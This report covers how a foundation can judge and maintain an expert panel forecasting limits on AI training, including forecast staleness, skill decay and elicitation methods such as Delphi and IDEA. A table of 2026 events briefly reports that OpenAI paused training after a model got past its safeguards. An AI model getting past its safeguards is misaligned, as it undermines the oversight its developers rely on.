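An organiser shouldn't assume that every old forecast about AI is too cautious. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares median forecasts for 2025 with the results. The forecasts were basically right about FrontierMath and RE-Bench, a test of AI research engineering, and fairly close on tests of using a computer and fixing software. But the median forecast for Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, was 20 percentage points too low. One likely reason, judging from the few dozen people who explained their answers, is that forecasters reasoned that the test was hard instead of extending its existing trend.

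A forecast that is too slow fails as soon as the event happens, but one that is too fast doesn't fail until its deadline. In May 2026, a forecast of 3 hours for the end of the year was already clearly too low, while a forecast of 12 hours still had more than seven months to come true. A list of failed forecasts compiled before the deadlines will therefore overrepresent those that were too slow.

The best-known forecast of a rapid transition to AGI is the scenario *AI 2027*. Todd cites an update from the AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario, that puts actual progress at 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace. At that rate, an event that the scenario placed two years after its start would happen 27 to 34 months after it (24/0.9 and 24/0.7). Revenue, however, grew faster than the scenario expected. *AI 2027* projected that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year in September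 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion.

The forecast also described the path its authors thought most likely, which isn't the same as a median forecast. Suppose someone gives AGI a 30% chance of arriving in 2027, 15% in each of 2028 and 2029, and 40% later. The most likely year is 2027, but the median is 2029, the first year by the end of which AGI is more likely than not to have arrived. If AGI arrives in 2028, a reader who took 2027 for the median will wrongly conclude that this person expected it too early.

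Todd also thinks AI company leaders have been slightly too optimistic. His rule of thumb is that developments they expected within six months took six to 18 months. He notes that most forecasters, himself included, were right not to expect large effects on economic growth or employment so soon. A forecaster whose expectations about AI test scores are badly out of date can therefore still have a reasonable view of AI's economic effects.

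### Revisions that come with reasons

A forecaster who explains a revision is more useful to an organiser than one who only supplies a new number. Todd gives two reasons why his early forecasts were too low. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would continue, so he often forecast halfway between the older trend and the newer one, but the faster trend continued. He also didn't appreciate that on a steadily rising logarithmic curve, an increase from 2% to 4% is as big a step as one from 10% to 20%.

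The second mistake quickly becomes expensive. Suppose a model scores 2% on a test and the next one, six months later, scores 4%. Someone who adds two points every six months expects 10% after two years. Someone who doubles the score expects 32%. (Doubling can't continue all the way to 100%, so the curve has to flatten eventually.)

Readers can use these explanations to work out which of Todd's other forecasts need correcting. If he misjudged the trend in test scores, his old estimates of when AI will do a week's programming are suspect too, though his view of how Congress will treat AI companies may be unaffected. Similarly, if the diplomat revises his forecast because he no longer thinks verification is technically hopeless, staff should ask him again about anything else that depended on that belief.

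Todd believes he had corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025 and that his forecasts were more accurate afterwards. However, this is his own assessment, and his formal score covers only five forecasts. Three of the outcomes fell within his stated range, and the other two forecasts were much too low. The institute does not seem to have published accuracy scores for the whole panel, though it plans to identify its most accurate members.

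### Old answers in new publications

A survey is usually dated by its publication, but its answers are older. LEAP's second wave collected answers from 18 August to 15 September 2025, and the institute released them on 10 November, eight weeks after the last reply. For its most recent survey, AI Impacts questioned more than 1,000 AI researchers in December 2024 and released the results in September 2026, about 21 months later.

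The LEAP experts' forecast for 2026 implies that time horizons double every seven months. At that rate, they would grow by a factor of about 1.2 in eight weeks and a factor of 8 in 21 months. A reader who treats the two surveys as equally current would be comparing opinions about very different technology.

One result in the AI Impacts survey was especially out of date. The median researcher expected AI to take until about 2054 to solve a major unsolved problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize Problems. Todd says that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, the month the survey came out, although formal validation could take several years. LEAP's experts had already been more optimistic in the late summer of 2025, when the median gave a 60% chance that AI would solve or substantially assist in solving such a problem by 2040. The two forecasts aren't directly comparable,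 because assisting with a solution is easier than producing one. Todd had given only a 7% chance of a solution by December 2027.

New publications also repeat old estimates. On 11 September 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute announced a dashboard of risk forecasts made by AI models. For human experts' views, its *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) cites the ninth wave of LEAP, which had closed three months earlier. The experts therefore gave their estimates before the leading laboratories endorsed a slower pace of development, which happened the day after the announcement. Anyone who quotes the experts' figures from the announcement should date them to May and June.

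Researchers sometimes correct a publication without surveying the panel again. According to a reader's comment on *Introducing LEAP*, the Forecasting Research Institute revised the report on its first waves after criticism of how it had presented one question about scenarios. An organiser who saved a copy should therefore check for a newer version of the report as well as a newer survey.

### What someone who stopped in February would have missed

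For the foundation's question, news about companies and governments matters more than test scores. The table lists some events in 2026 after February. The first three entries come from the ninth wave of LEAP, which the Forecasting Research Institute describes in *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*.

| 2026 | Event | Bearing on a verified limit |
|---|---|---|
| Spring | Anthropic voluntarily withholds its Mythos model | A company restrains itself, but over release and not training |
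| 12 June | The US government suspends foreign nationals' access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 | Washington is willing to restrict a model already in use |
| August | Enforcement powers in Article 93 of the EU's AI Act are due to take effect | Some panellists thought these might lead to the first government restriction on a release |
| 12 September | The four biggest AI laboratories endorse a slower pace | More companies may be willing, though none is bound |
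| September | OpenAI pauses much of its training and evaluation after a model gets past its safeguards | A leading developer stops at some cost to itself, without an outside inspector |
| Autumn | OpenAI's chief scientist proposes perplexity as a common measure, and OpenAI asks lawmakers whether a joint slowdown would be legal | Verification and competition law become practical problems |
| November | Amodei proposes letting regulators block training or deployment | A law could impose a limit if companies don't agree on one |
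| 30 November | Anthropic says it has delayed pre-training its next model until at least January | Another delay that outsiders can't audit |

None of these events is an externally verified limit on training, so a panellist who missed all of them could still correctly say that no such limit exists. But they might justify that with a false claim, such as that no leading developer would pause its training.

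The news has mixed implications for the forecast. The September endorsements make an agreement look more likely. Anthropic's delay might do the same by showing that a company can wait without serious harm to itself, or it might reduce the pressure for an agreement by letting companies claim that they already restrain themselves. Two well-informed panellists could read the whole table and revise their forecasts in opposite directions. The diplomat has missed at least everything from September onwards, so his number might be too high or too low.

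### Recognising a stale forecast

Outdated views are easiest to spot in near-term forecasts. If a panellist's written answer predicts a three-hour time horizon by the end of 2026, staff can see that she last updated her view of AI capabilities before May. That is a reason to ask her again about anything that depends on capabilities, such as whether companies will become frightened enough to slow down, but not to shift all her forecasts by a fixed amount. The LEAP panellists who underestimated the time horizon may still be right that AGI is a long way off. In the same survey, the median expert expected AGI in 2050, using a demanding definition and assuming that it arrives this century.

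The foundation can prepare for this by asking each panellist a few short-range questions alongside the forecast for 2028. One might be whether Anthropic will have begun pre-training its next model by the end of March 2027. If a panellist was confident that it would and it hasn't, staff have a reason to ask for a new long-range forecast before the old one is two years out of date.

A panellist's reasons are often more useful than the numbers for telling whether a forecast is out of date. Someone may argue from the weaknesses of a model that its developer has since replaced, or describe as hypothetical something that has already happened. The economist might write that a limit is unlikely because governments have never restricted access to a leading AI model, which was true in February but not after 12 June. Staff can find such errors by underlining every factual claim about the present and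 checking when it was last true. Old examples don't always make a forecast stale, though. If the historian cites nuclear inspections from the 1990s as a precedent, the 2026 news doesn't make that evidence obsolete.

Staff should also look for forecasts that have stayed the same through major news, though this doesn't prove that a forecast is out of date. In the ninth wave, which closed on 10 June, the median expert and the median superforecaster both gave a 50% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Two days after the wave closed, the United States issued its directive on Anthropic's models, but this didn't resolve the question because the models were already public.

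Panellists who expected restrictions to come late had given two reasons. The first was that governments usually regulate how people use a product rather than its release. The directive fitted this pattern, so a panellist who relied on the first reason could have followed the news closely and kept the same forecast. The second was that voluntary restraint by companies would replace government action, and a panellist who relied on that had more cause to reconsider. Staff would need to know each panellist's reason to tell whether an unchanged forecast was out of date.

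An unchanged number can also conceal a change of mind, because the deadline gets closer. Suppose that the diplomat settled on 40% at the end of March 2026, 33 months before the end of 2028, and thought the limit equally likely to arrive in any month if it hadn't arrived already. At the start of December, 25 months remain. With no other news, his forecast should have fallen to

1 − (1 − 0.40)^(25/33) ≈ 0.32

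If he catches up on the autumn's events and still answers 40%, he has in effect raised his forecast by eight points, from 32%. His odds have gone from 0.32/0.68, or about 0.47 to 1, to about 0.67 to 1. He must therefore consider the news about 1.4 times as likely in a world where companies accept a verified limit by 2028 as in a world where they don't. That seems a reasonable reading of the September endorsements. If he never heard about them, his 40% is eight points too high by his own reasoning.

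How far his forecast should fall depends on when he expected the limit to arrive. Companies and governments need time to negotiate, so he may have thought there was almost no chance of a limit before 2028. In that case, he would learn very little from eight quiet months in 2026 and would have no reason to lower his forecast.

A panellist's past revisions can also suggest that her current forecast is out of date. If she expects next month's news to raise her forecast, she should raise it now, so her revisions should average about zero over many questions. Someone who has had to raise nearly every forecast of AI test scores has probably been reacting too slowly. The evidence is weaker if all the questions depended on the same unexpected burst of progress. Staff should look at the size of the revisions as well as how many went up or down, because a forecast with a deadline often drifts down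 a little each month and then jumps when something happens.

No study seems to have tested whether these signs identify the less accurate forecasts on an AI panel. But they are easy to check, and staff need them only to decide whom to ask again. Staff could ask the diplomat which events since the spring have mattered most for the question and how each affected his estimate. If he brings up OpenAI's pause and explains why a delay without an inspector left him at 40%, they can keep his answer. If he talks only about the inspection regimes he studied in the spring, they should have him catch up on the autumn before they use his number. Giving his forecast less weight because of its age would be cruder than asking him, and he is still available.

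## Keeping panellists in practice

The former tournament forecaster on the foundation's panel is well informed about limits on AI training, but she hasn't made a scored forecast in five years. She may have become worse at turning evidence into probabilities.

No study seems to have measured whether AI strategists lose their forecasting ability without practice. The nearest evidence comes from volunteers who kept forecasting world politics and from people in other fields who stopped using a skill.

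### How long accuracy lasts

In *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction*, Atanasov and Himmelstein (2023) define forecasting skill as consistently doing well relative to other people over many questions, which leaves less room for luck. By this definition, skill varied among the volunteers in the Good Judgment Project, whom Tetlock and Mellers recruited for IARPA's contest. In *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, Mellers, Stone and colleagues (2015) followed 743 of these volunteers through the first two years and 199 questions. After 25 questions had closed, the researchers identified the 100 most accurate and 100 least accurate people, who had attempted about 15 questions each. Over the remaining questions, the first group stayed more accurate than the second, by an average of 0.54 standard deviations.

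AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* reports a correlation of 0.65 between one year's accuracy and the next year's across all the project's forecasters. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2016) reports that about 70% of the first year's superforecasters (the top 2%) kept their status in the second year.

The 70% is surprisingly high. If scores follow a bell curve and have a year-to-year correlation of 0.65, only about 27% of the top 2% should still be in the top 2% a year later, because many of them will have been lucky the first time. Part of the difference probably comes from the superforecasters' elite teams. Association for Psychological Science's *Superforecasters* describes how members of these teams shared more news and asked each other more questions than other forecasters did. *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method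 of Improving Probabilistic Predictions* reports that superforecasters' accuracy did not fall back towards the average in either of two years. But they were forecasting constantly alongside other skilled forecasters, so their results are a poor guide to the accuracy of someone who stopped forecasting in 2021.

Previous participation alone did not make forecasters significantly more accurate. In the third year, untrained veterans did slightly worse than untrained newcomers. Practice may still have helped people who worked at it. Abstract reasoning test scores had a correlation of −0.22 with Brier scores on the first 50 questions but only −0.10 on the last 50 (the correlations are negative because lower Brier scores are better). One explanation is that people who were weaker at abstract reasoning caught up through practice.

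### An hour of training

At the start of each season, the organisers randomly assigned about half of the new forecasters to a training course of about an hour. It taught them to look for base rates, combine conflicting sources and revise their forecasts when news arrived. Over the four years, trained forecasters' Brier scores were 10%, 12%, 6% and 7% better than untrained forecasters' scores.

The trained group was still ahead at the end of each season, about nine months after the course. Nobody knows how much longer the benefit would have lasted, because trainees who came back for another season took the training again and had been forecasting in the meantime. The former tournament forecaster may have had the same training, but no one has tested how much of the benefit remains after five years without practice.

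In the fourth year, trained forecasters ticked which of ten principles they had used in explaining each forecast. Only one principle, comparing the question with similar past cases, was associated with significantly better forecasts. This doesn't prove that the comparisons improved the forecasts, since forecasters chose when to make them. Even if they did, comparison may be the part of the training that helps the foundation least, because a verified limit on AI training has hardly any precedent.

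Working with other people may improve accuracy more than training does. Entropic Thoughts' *Forecasting Accuracy*, a summary of a 2021 paper co-written by Tetlock and Mellers, reports that training slightly reduces the noise in people's forecasts and working in a team reduces it a lot. An organiser could ask panellists to practise in pairs, which costs little more than practising alone.

### Frequent, small revisions

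Mellers and colleagues also found that people who made more forecasts per question had lower (better) Brier scores. The correlation was −0.49, so the number of forecasts per question accounted for about 24% of the variation in accuracy (0.49² ≈ 0.24). People who spent more time thinking before a forecast also had better scores, with a correlation of −0.30, but the number of questions attempted had no significant relationship with accuracy. This suggests that a panellist with spare time should revisit questions she has already answered instead of attempting new ones.

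In *Small steps to accuracy*, Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues (2020) examined revisions over all four years. They studied 515 people who worked alone on 481 questions, half of which were open for 81 days or less. They measured each person's habits on one half of the questions and accuracy on the other. The table shows their model's predicted scores for someone who is low or high on one habit (one standard deviation below or above the mean) and average on the others. The tournament used the doubled Brier scale, on which an average untrained forecaster scored 0.36.

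| Habit | Low | Predicted score | High | Predicted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasts per question | 1.1 | 0.39 | 2.8 | 0.33 |
| Average size of a revision | 10 points | 0.33 | 31 points | 0.39 |
| Share of forecasts that repeat the previous number | 1% | 0.35 | 37% | 0.37 |

Training improved the predicted score from 0.36 to 0.34, so each of the first two habits made more difference than the course did.

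People who made small revisions were more accurate from their first forecast, so they had less to correct. People who revised often were no better than others on their first forecasts, but their last forecasts were more accurate. Superforecasters made small revisions and made them often. After joining the elite teams, they made 5.1 forecasts per question and changed them by 11 percentage points on average, compared with 2.0 forecasts and 20 points for the main sample.

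Paying panellists for each revision might not improve their forecasts. A commenter on *Are “superforecasters” a real phenomenon?* argues that rewarding a habit of successful people can break its link with success, as would happen if someone paid players of an online game to spend money on it. The training experiment supports this caution. Trained forecasters made smaller and more frequent revisions, according to the researchers' own account in Scientific American. But the course aimed at accuracy rather than any particular pattern of updating, so the better revisions were probably a result of better reasoning.

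Small updates may also work less well for forecasts about AI than they did in the tournament. If Congress passed a law allowing regulators to block training, a panellist who changed a forecast by only 11 points might be reacting far too little.

### Skills that people stop using

Researchers in other fields have measured how much skill people lose when they stop practising. A 1998 meta-analysis by Winfred Arthur and colleagues, *Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention*, combined 189 results from 53 articles. After more than a year without practice, performance had fallen by about 1.4 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person then did worse than 92% of people had just after training. Performance fell more on mental tasks than on physical ones, and more on tasks that demanded accuracy than on those that demanded speed.

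Forecasting is a mental task that demands accuracy, so the former tournament forecaster has reason to worry. But the studies covered people who had stopped doing a task altogether, and she still reads about AI, argues about it and changes her mind. She no longer states probabilities or finds out how wrong they were, so any loss may be mostly in her calibration. She also had years of practice before she stopped, and well-practised skills tend to last longer than newly learned ones. The figure of 1.4 standard deviations is therefore a reason to check her forecasting, but it doesn't show how much she has lost.

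People lost less skill when the later test resembled the conditions in which they had learned. This probably applies to forecasting too, in which case practice questions should resemble the ones the panel will face. For a panel on AI, questions about laboratories and regulators would be better practice than questions about elections.

Performance can also decline in people who keep working in their field. In 2005, Niteesh Choudhry, Robert Fletcher and Stephen Soumerai reviewed 62 evaluations of how doctors' years in practice related to the quality of their care. In 32 of these, doctors with more years in practice did worse on every outcome measured, and in another 13 they did worse on some. In only one did they do better on every outcome.

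Doctors with more years in practice also trained longer ago, so they may have kept their skill but missed changes in recommended treatment. Their problem would then be closer to the diplomat's than to the former tournament forecaster's. Reviewers can also compare a doctor's decisions with accepted guidelines, which AI strategy doesn't have. The review still gives the foundation a reason not to treat 15 years in AI policy as evidence of current skill.

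### When immersion makes people rigid

Long experience could harm a panellist's judgement in another way. The management scholar Erik Dane argued in 2010 that as people become expert in a field, their mental models of it become more stable, so they are slower to adapt when it changes. He called this "cognitive entrenchment". He didn't think it was inevitable, and expected less of it among experts who work in changing conditions or spend time on matters outside their field.

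Dane's argument implies that rapid change in AI may help keep strategists flexible about capabilities. They can still be rigid about politics, because feedback on politics comes much more slowly than feedback on test scores. Working across fields gives generalist strategic thinkers some protection from rigidity, unless they apply the same theory to every field, as Tetlock's hedgehogs did.

Dane's paper is theoretical, and earlier research on chess players supports only part of its argument. In 2008, Merim Bilalić, Peter McLeod and Fernand Gobet gave strong players problems that had a familiar solution and a better, less familiar one. The familiar solution often stopped experts from finding the better one, and they performed like players three standard deviations weaker. But stronger experts were less affected. More expertise may therefore reduce rigidity in chess, although chess players learn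 quickly and clearly when they have chosen a bad move.

Some practitioners think immersion is worth the risk. Ajeya Cotra, who led Open Philanthropy's grant-making on technical AI safety in 2024 and now works at METR, said in 80,000 Hours' *It's Crunch Time* (2026) that "having done the homework" changes the details of people's decisions, sometimes with a large effect. This is her opinion about the quality of decisions, not the accuracy of forecasts. Wiblin, who interviewed her, notes that she came third out of 413 people in a forecasting contest on AI developments. But in March 2026 she published an article saying that she had underestimated AI again, because some of her January predictions were already starting to come true.

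It is hard to tell from a panellist's forecasts alone whether she is entrenched. Small revisions can mean that her first forecast was good or that she is ignoring the news. Repeating the same forecast is also weak evidence of entrenchment, since in the tournament it was associated with only slightly worse scores.

### A routine for a standing panel

A foundation that plans to consult the same panellists until the end of 2028 can keep them in practice with three regular exercises. The times in the table are rough guesses for a panel of 12.

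| Exercise | How often | Each panellist's time per quarter | Staff time per quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast short-dated questions and revise each one twice | 12 questions a quarter | 4 hours | 9 hours |
| Write a dated note of what changed one's mind | At each change to the main forecast | 30 minutes | 1 hour |
| Forecast the main question again without seeing the old number | Once a quarter | 30 minutes | 3 hours |

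That comes to 60 hours of panellists' time a quarter. At a hypothetical fee of $150 an hour, the foundation would pay them $9,000 a quarter, or $72,000 over two years. It would also need 13 hours of staff time each quarter.

The short-dated questions should resolve within three months and come from the different parts of the main question. Staff might ask whether, by 31 March 2027, two laboratories will publish perplexity scores calculated the same way, or whether a congressional committee will vote on a bill that would allow regulators to block training. The foundation should pay panellists for taking part, as the tournament did.

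These questions are better as practice than as a test. Suppose staff want to know whether the former tournament forecaster has become worse relative to the rest of the panel. To have an 80% chance of detecting a drop of δ in her relative score, at the usual 5% significance level, they need about

n = 8 × (σ/δ)²

questions, where σ is the standard deviation of the gap between her score and the panel's from one question to the next. If σ is 0.15 and the drop is 0.05 (both invented, on the ordinary Brier scale), they need 72 questions, which would take 18 months at 12 a quarter. One bad quarter says very little about her.

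The notes can be short. The diplomat might write: "12 September. Four laboratories endorse a slower pace. From 25% to 29%, because none of them is bound." Hindsight can't distort a note written on the day, and the note shows staff which beliefs his forecast depends on. But people sometimes change a number first and find a reason afterwards, so the notes aren't a perfect record of their thinking. Panellists will probably write more honestly if only staff can read them.

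For the quarterly forecast, staff should hide the panellist's earlier numbers until she has finished. If she is likely to remember the last one, they can ask for a year instead of a probability, as in the screening call. She then looks at both answers and explains the difference. This works against entrenchment because she has to rebuild her forecast instead of adjusting the old one. The main drawback is false alarms, since people's answers vary from day to day. If a panellist's answers a fortnight apart typically differ by about 6 points, a gap of less than 12 is probably not worth discussing.

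The whole routine takes each panellist five hours a quarter. Forecasters in the tournament's fourth year reported spending about four hours a week, or roughly 50 hours a quarter. Nobody knows whether a tenth of that time is enough to maintain the skill. The routine isn't worth it for a panel that meets only once.

Every panel needs a rule for people who return after a break. A reasonable rule is that anyone who has made fewer than ten scored forecasts in the past 12 months should practise before her probability counts. The threshold is a judgement, informed by evidence that trained forecasters kept their advantage for about nine months while they were active, and that the largest losses of skill in Arthur's review came after a year without practice. The rule covers only forecasting skill, so staff have to check separately whether a returning panellist has worked on the question and followed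 the news.

The former tournament forecaster would prepare with an hour of training, followed by ten questions that resolve within four weeks. At 15 minutes a question, this would take her three and a half hours, and staff would need perhaps eight hours to write and score the questions. The month's delay is a bigger drawback, but she would learn little from practice without seeing the results. She can still explain to the foundation now how a limit might come about, and give her probability in January.

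Staff should record a panellist's forecast for 2028 both before and after the practice. If her forecast falls from 40% to 20% in a month without important news, the practice may have changed how she turns evidence into a number. A single case would prove nothing, but organisers could pool such records to begin measuring how much skill people lose during a break.

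## Briefing the panel and asking the questions

Panellists who know the question, follow the news and forecast regularly can still give poor answers in a badly run meeting. Suppose the foundation gathers its 12 panellists on a video call and invites a former minister to speak first. She says 40%. The next panellist had 10% in mind, but he says 30% because the minister is far more distinguished. If the others also defer to her, the foundation ends the hour with 12 forecasts that mostly reflect her opinion.

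### Delphi, SHELF and IDEA

Researchers at RAND developed the Delphi method in the 1950s to deal with this problem. Panellists answer a questionnaire alone. A coordinator sends everyone an anonymous summary of the answers and reasons, and the panellists answer again, often over several rounds. They don't know which answer came from the minister, so her rank doesn't influence them. Delphi protects them less from pressure to agree with the majority, because a panellist who is far from the median may move towards it without having seen a good reason. In an early experiment that Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer reported in 1963, seven experts estimated how many atomic bombs would cripple American arms production. The highest estimate was about 100 times the lowest in the first round and about twice the lowest by the end, but nobody has found out whether they converged on the right number.

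SHELF, the Sheffield Elicitation Framework, comes from the statisticians Anthony O'Hagan and Jeremy Oakley. Each expert first makes a private judgement, usually starting with the highest and lowest plausible values, because people who start with a best guess tend to give too narrow a range. The experts then compare their judgements, and a facilitator helps them agree on a single set of probabilities that an impartial observer might hold after hearing the whole discussion. This guards against an average that nobody on the panel could defend, but the facilitator has to keep the minister from dominating. SHELF is also a poor fit for the foundation's question, because panellists who disagree about Congress would have to negotiate a number.

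IDEA stands for "investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate". Panellists study the question and make a private estimate, discuss why their estimates differ, and then make a second private estimate. The organiser averages the second estimates. Panellists can therefore learn from each other without having to agree, and those who were polite about a minister's view during the discussion can still disregard it in their second estimate.

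Most tests of these procedures use questions whose answers researchers could soon check. In their reviews of Delphi experiments, the psychologists Gene Rowe and George Wright counted 12 studies in which Delphi was more accurate than the average of individual answers, two in which it was less accurate, and two ties. Many of the participants were students answering general-knowledge questions. Victoria Hemming and colleagues tested IDEA in 2018 on 14 future events on the Great Barrier Reef, with 76 people in eight groups. Group averages were almost always more accurate than individual estimates, and estimates improved after discussion, partly because people had cleared up ambiguities in the questions.

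Seeing other people's answers doesn't always make a group more accurate. Jan Lorenz and colleagues found in 2011 that students who saw one another's answers to factual questions gave more similar answers and became more confident, but their average did not become more accurate. In 2018, Joaquin Navajas and colleagues reported better results from a crowd of more than 5,000 people in Buenos Aires, who discussed general-knowledge questions in groups of five. The average of just four groups' agreed answers was more accurate than the average of everybody's individual answers. The results may differ because the people in Buenos Aires could exchange reasons, while the students saw only numbers. This is a good argument for always circulating estimates with the reasons behind them.

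No one seems to have run a scored test of this kind on AI strategy. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament measured agreement, and Karger (2023), in *Forecasting existential risks*, called it puzzling that participants had not converged after months of debate, despite incentives to persuade each other. But agreement doesn't measure accuracy, since a panel can become more accurate without converging or converge on a wrong answer.

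### Will the US government build advanced AI?

*The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development* describes an IDEA workshop on a question much like the foundation's. The organisers, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, asked whether the US government would lead the project that builds the first AI system able to speed up AI research tenfold. They counted a project as government-led only if the government both decided when to start and stop development and acquired the finished model. Participants had to assume that the system would first appear in the United States by the end of 2035.

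The organisers listed 82 candidates and invited 26, of whom 11 took part. Six were professional forecasters and five were experts on US AI policy, with experience in places such as the Department of Defense, the CIA and the public-sector divisions of two AI companies. The online workshop lasted three hours. After some training in calibration, participants privately gave their forecasts and reasons. They then saw everyone else's forecasts and reasons under pseudonyms, along with data on 35 past American innovations. A facilitator from RAND led a discussion, and everyone forecast again.

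The historical data came in five groups.

| Type of past innovation | Share led by the US government |
|---|---|
| Megaprojects, costing more than 0.1% of GDP | 78% |
| Ambitious scientific and engineering projects | 63% |
| Technologies with both beneficial and harmful uses | 57% |
| General-purpose technologies, such as the computer | 40% |
| Earlier AI developments | 23% |

Participants could choose how much weight to give each group. With equal weights, the organisers' statistical tool estimated a 59% chance of a government-led project, with a 90% interval from 21% to 88%.

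The participants' final forecasts averaged 34%, with the policy experts at 40% and the professional forecasters at 28%. People who have worked in government may understand better what it can do, or they may overrate it. But the groups were so small that one or two unusual people could account for the gap. Each participant also gave a range that they were 90% sure would contain the answer of an ideally informed forecaster. On average, these ranges ran from 11% to 61%.

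The organisers then asked about five ways in which the government might lead a project. Participants gave 14% to a consortium of laboratories, 9% to a single private contractor, 4% to a government laboratory, 4% to nationalising a company partway through, and 3% to legally compelling a company to do the work. These add up to 34%, which matches the overall forecast. Seven of the 11 participants gave answers that added up exactly to their own overall forecast, and only one was out by more than a percentage point.

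Three participants thought competition with China might push the government to start a project. Four expected the government to leave development to the private sector, and four thought the system might arrive before the government could organise itself. Three thought the government was more likely to acquire a system somebody else had already built, which would not count.

The organisers concluded that the workshop changed few minds, because first forecasts accounted for 90% of the variation in final ones (R² = 0.9). But R² is unaffected by a shift that everyone shares. If three people move from 10%, 30% and 50% to 20%, 40% and 60%, R² is 1, even though the average rises by 10 percentage points. Individual changes in the workshop were fairly small, but eight of the 11 participants wrote that the historical data had led them to raise their forecasts.

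The choice of historical comparisons therefore mattered. Participants who said which group had influenced them mentioned megaprojects most often, and that group had the highest share of government projects. The share among earlier AI developments was 23%, so the same people might well have lowered their forecasts if the organisers had shown them only that group. Participants gained access to the data and to each other's forecasts at the same stage, so only their written comments can separate the two influences.

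The question is still open, and what the government did in 2026 does not meet the organisers' definition. It suspended foreign nationals' access to Anthropic's models in June, but it did not build or acquire a system. Amodei's proposal to let regulators block training would not meet the definition either, because the organisers ruled out a case where the White House can halt a training run but the company keeps control of the model. However, some of the participants' reasons are weaker now. Three doubted that the political climate would allow legal compulsion, but the June directive showed that Washington will coerce an AI company in at least some circumstances. Two thought rivalry would make a consortium difficult, but the four biggest laboratories have since endorsed a common position on pace, which slightly weakens that objection. Anyone who needs the forecast today should ask the question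 again instead of quoting 34%.

The workshop's organisers asked participants to assume that the government led a project and to estimate how likely the military or intelligence agencies were to control it. Several participants overlooked the assumption, so their early answers were invalid. They discovered the mistake during the workshop and could correct their answers, which people who answer a survey alone usually can't do.

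### A share of votes is not a probability

In its first wave, LEAP described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress up to the end of 2030. It asked experts "what percent of LEAP panelists will choose" each description as the best match then. The average expert answered 23% for rapid progress. Murphy and colleagues first reported this as a 23% chance that rapid progress would be the best match, but the share of panelists expected to choose a description can be very different from the chance that it is the best match.

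Suppose one panellist thinks rapid progress has a 10% chance. If it happens, she expects 77% of the panel to recognise it. If it doesn't, she expects 17% to choose "rapid" anyway, because people disagree about what they are seeing. The share she should expect is

0.10 × 77% + 0.90 × 17% = 23%

A second panellist thinks rapid progress has a 25% chance and has more faith in the panel. He expects 80% to choose "rapid" if it happens and 4% if it doesn't:

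0.25 × 80% + 0.75 × 4% = 23%

They both answer 23%, but he thinks rapid progress is two and a half times as likely as she does, and nobody could work out either belief from that answer.

The blogger titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, found three different questions in the survey's report. Panellists had forecast a share of votes, a footnote described the chance that the panel would choose "rapid", and the main text gave the chance of rapid progress itself. Bouchard (2025), in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, compared the mistake to treating a forecast that a candidate will win 55% of the vote as a 55% chance of winning. Panellists probably mixed up the three questions too. The survey question filled three and a half pages, mostly with descriptions of the scenarios, and one superforecaster on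 the panel admitted that he had misread it.

The Forecasting Research Institute asked about votes so that it could score the forecasts. In 2030, people may disagree about whether progress was rapid, but anyone can count how many panellists say it was. Karger added that the question separates a stubborn panellist's own view from what he expects his colleagues to say. Karger also argued that the error did not greatly affect the report's five main findings, and titotal accepted that it did not invalidate the rest of the report.

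By early December 2025, the institute had corrected the wording. The report now says that the average expert expects 23% of panellists to choose rapid progress. That sentence is true, but readers still can't tell from it what panellists thought they were answering. The first version had also reached the press by then. Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* reported how little credence the experts gave to the technology leaders' timeline of rapid progress. In the spring of 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel for timelines to a rapid-progress scenario.

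The correction did not address Bouchard's other objection, that even the slow scenario was close to AGI and that calling it "slow" would push people's expectations up. The scenario included household robots that could load a dishwasher and AI that could do half of all freelance programming jobs lasting about eight hours. One of the report's authors replied that some panellists believed the slow scenario had already happened. If panellists disagree that much about the present, their forecasts will differ even if they agree about the pace of change.

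As a remedy, titotal proposed asking for the probability of the event first, then adding a question that can be scored. The foundation could ask for the chance that two companies will have accepted a verified limit by the end of 2028, and then for the chance that a named committee of three will rule that they have. A panellist who answers 20% and 30% expects the committee to count something she would not. Staff should find out what it is before using either number.

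### Respondents who answer their own question

An interviewer can notice when someone changes the question, but that doesn't always solve the problem. *Big Picture AI Safety* (McLean, 2024) reports 17 interviews with AI safety researchers for the research organisation FAR AI. McLean defined human-level AI as a system that can do roughly all economically valuable cognitive tasks more cheaply than a person. Participants often told him they preferred another definition or found a different question more interesting, and answered that instead. When he asked about existential catastrophe, some talked about AI taking over and others about permanent damage to society.

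McLean counted seven people who expected the first human-level AI to resemble today's language models and four who did not. But two of the seven gave an answer about priorities, saying that researchers should concentrate on this possibility however likely it was, because they can study language models now and can't study systems that don't exist. The other six of the 17 shouldn't be counted on either side, since McLean did not raise every topic in every interview. He also gradually changed his questions in response to feedback, which probably improved the later interviews but made them harder to compare with the earlier ones.

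The foundation could use interviews like these before the panel meets to learn how panellists think, though they are a poor source of percentages. If three panellists want to talk about a limit on releasing models rather than on training them, staff can add a separate question about releases. Staff should also have each panellist restate the main question in her own words before answering it.

### Dividing a long list

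Experts' limited attention is a further constraint when a funder has many questions. *Expert Survey* (O'Brien, Dolan et al., 2025) covered 105 areas of research on AI reliability and security. Experts rated how much a solution in each area would reduce severe harm and how much progress $10 million would buy over two years. Rating every area would have required 210 answers per person. The researchers instead sorted the areas into 20 categories and asked experts to choose the categories they knew about. The 53 experts completed 546 assessments in all.

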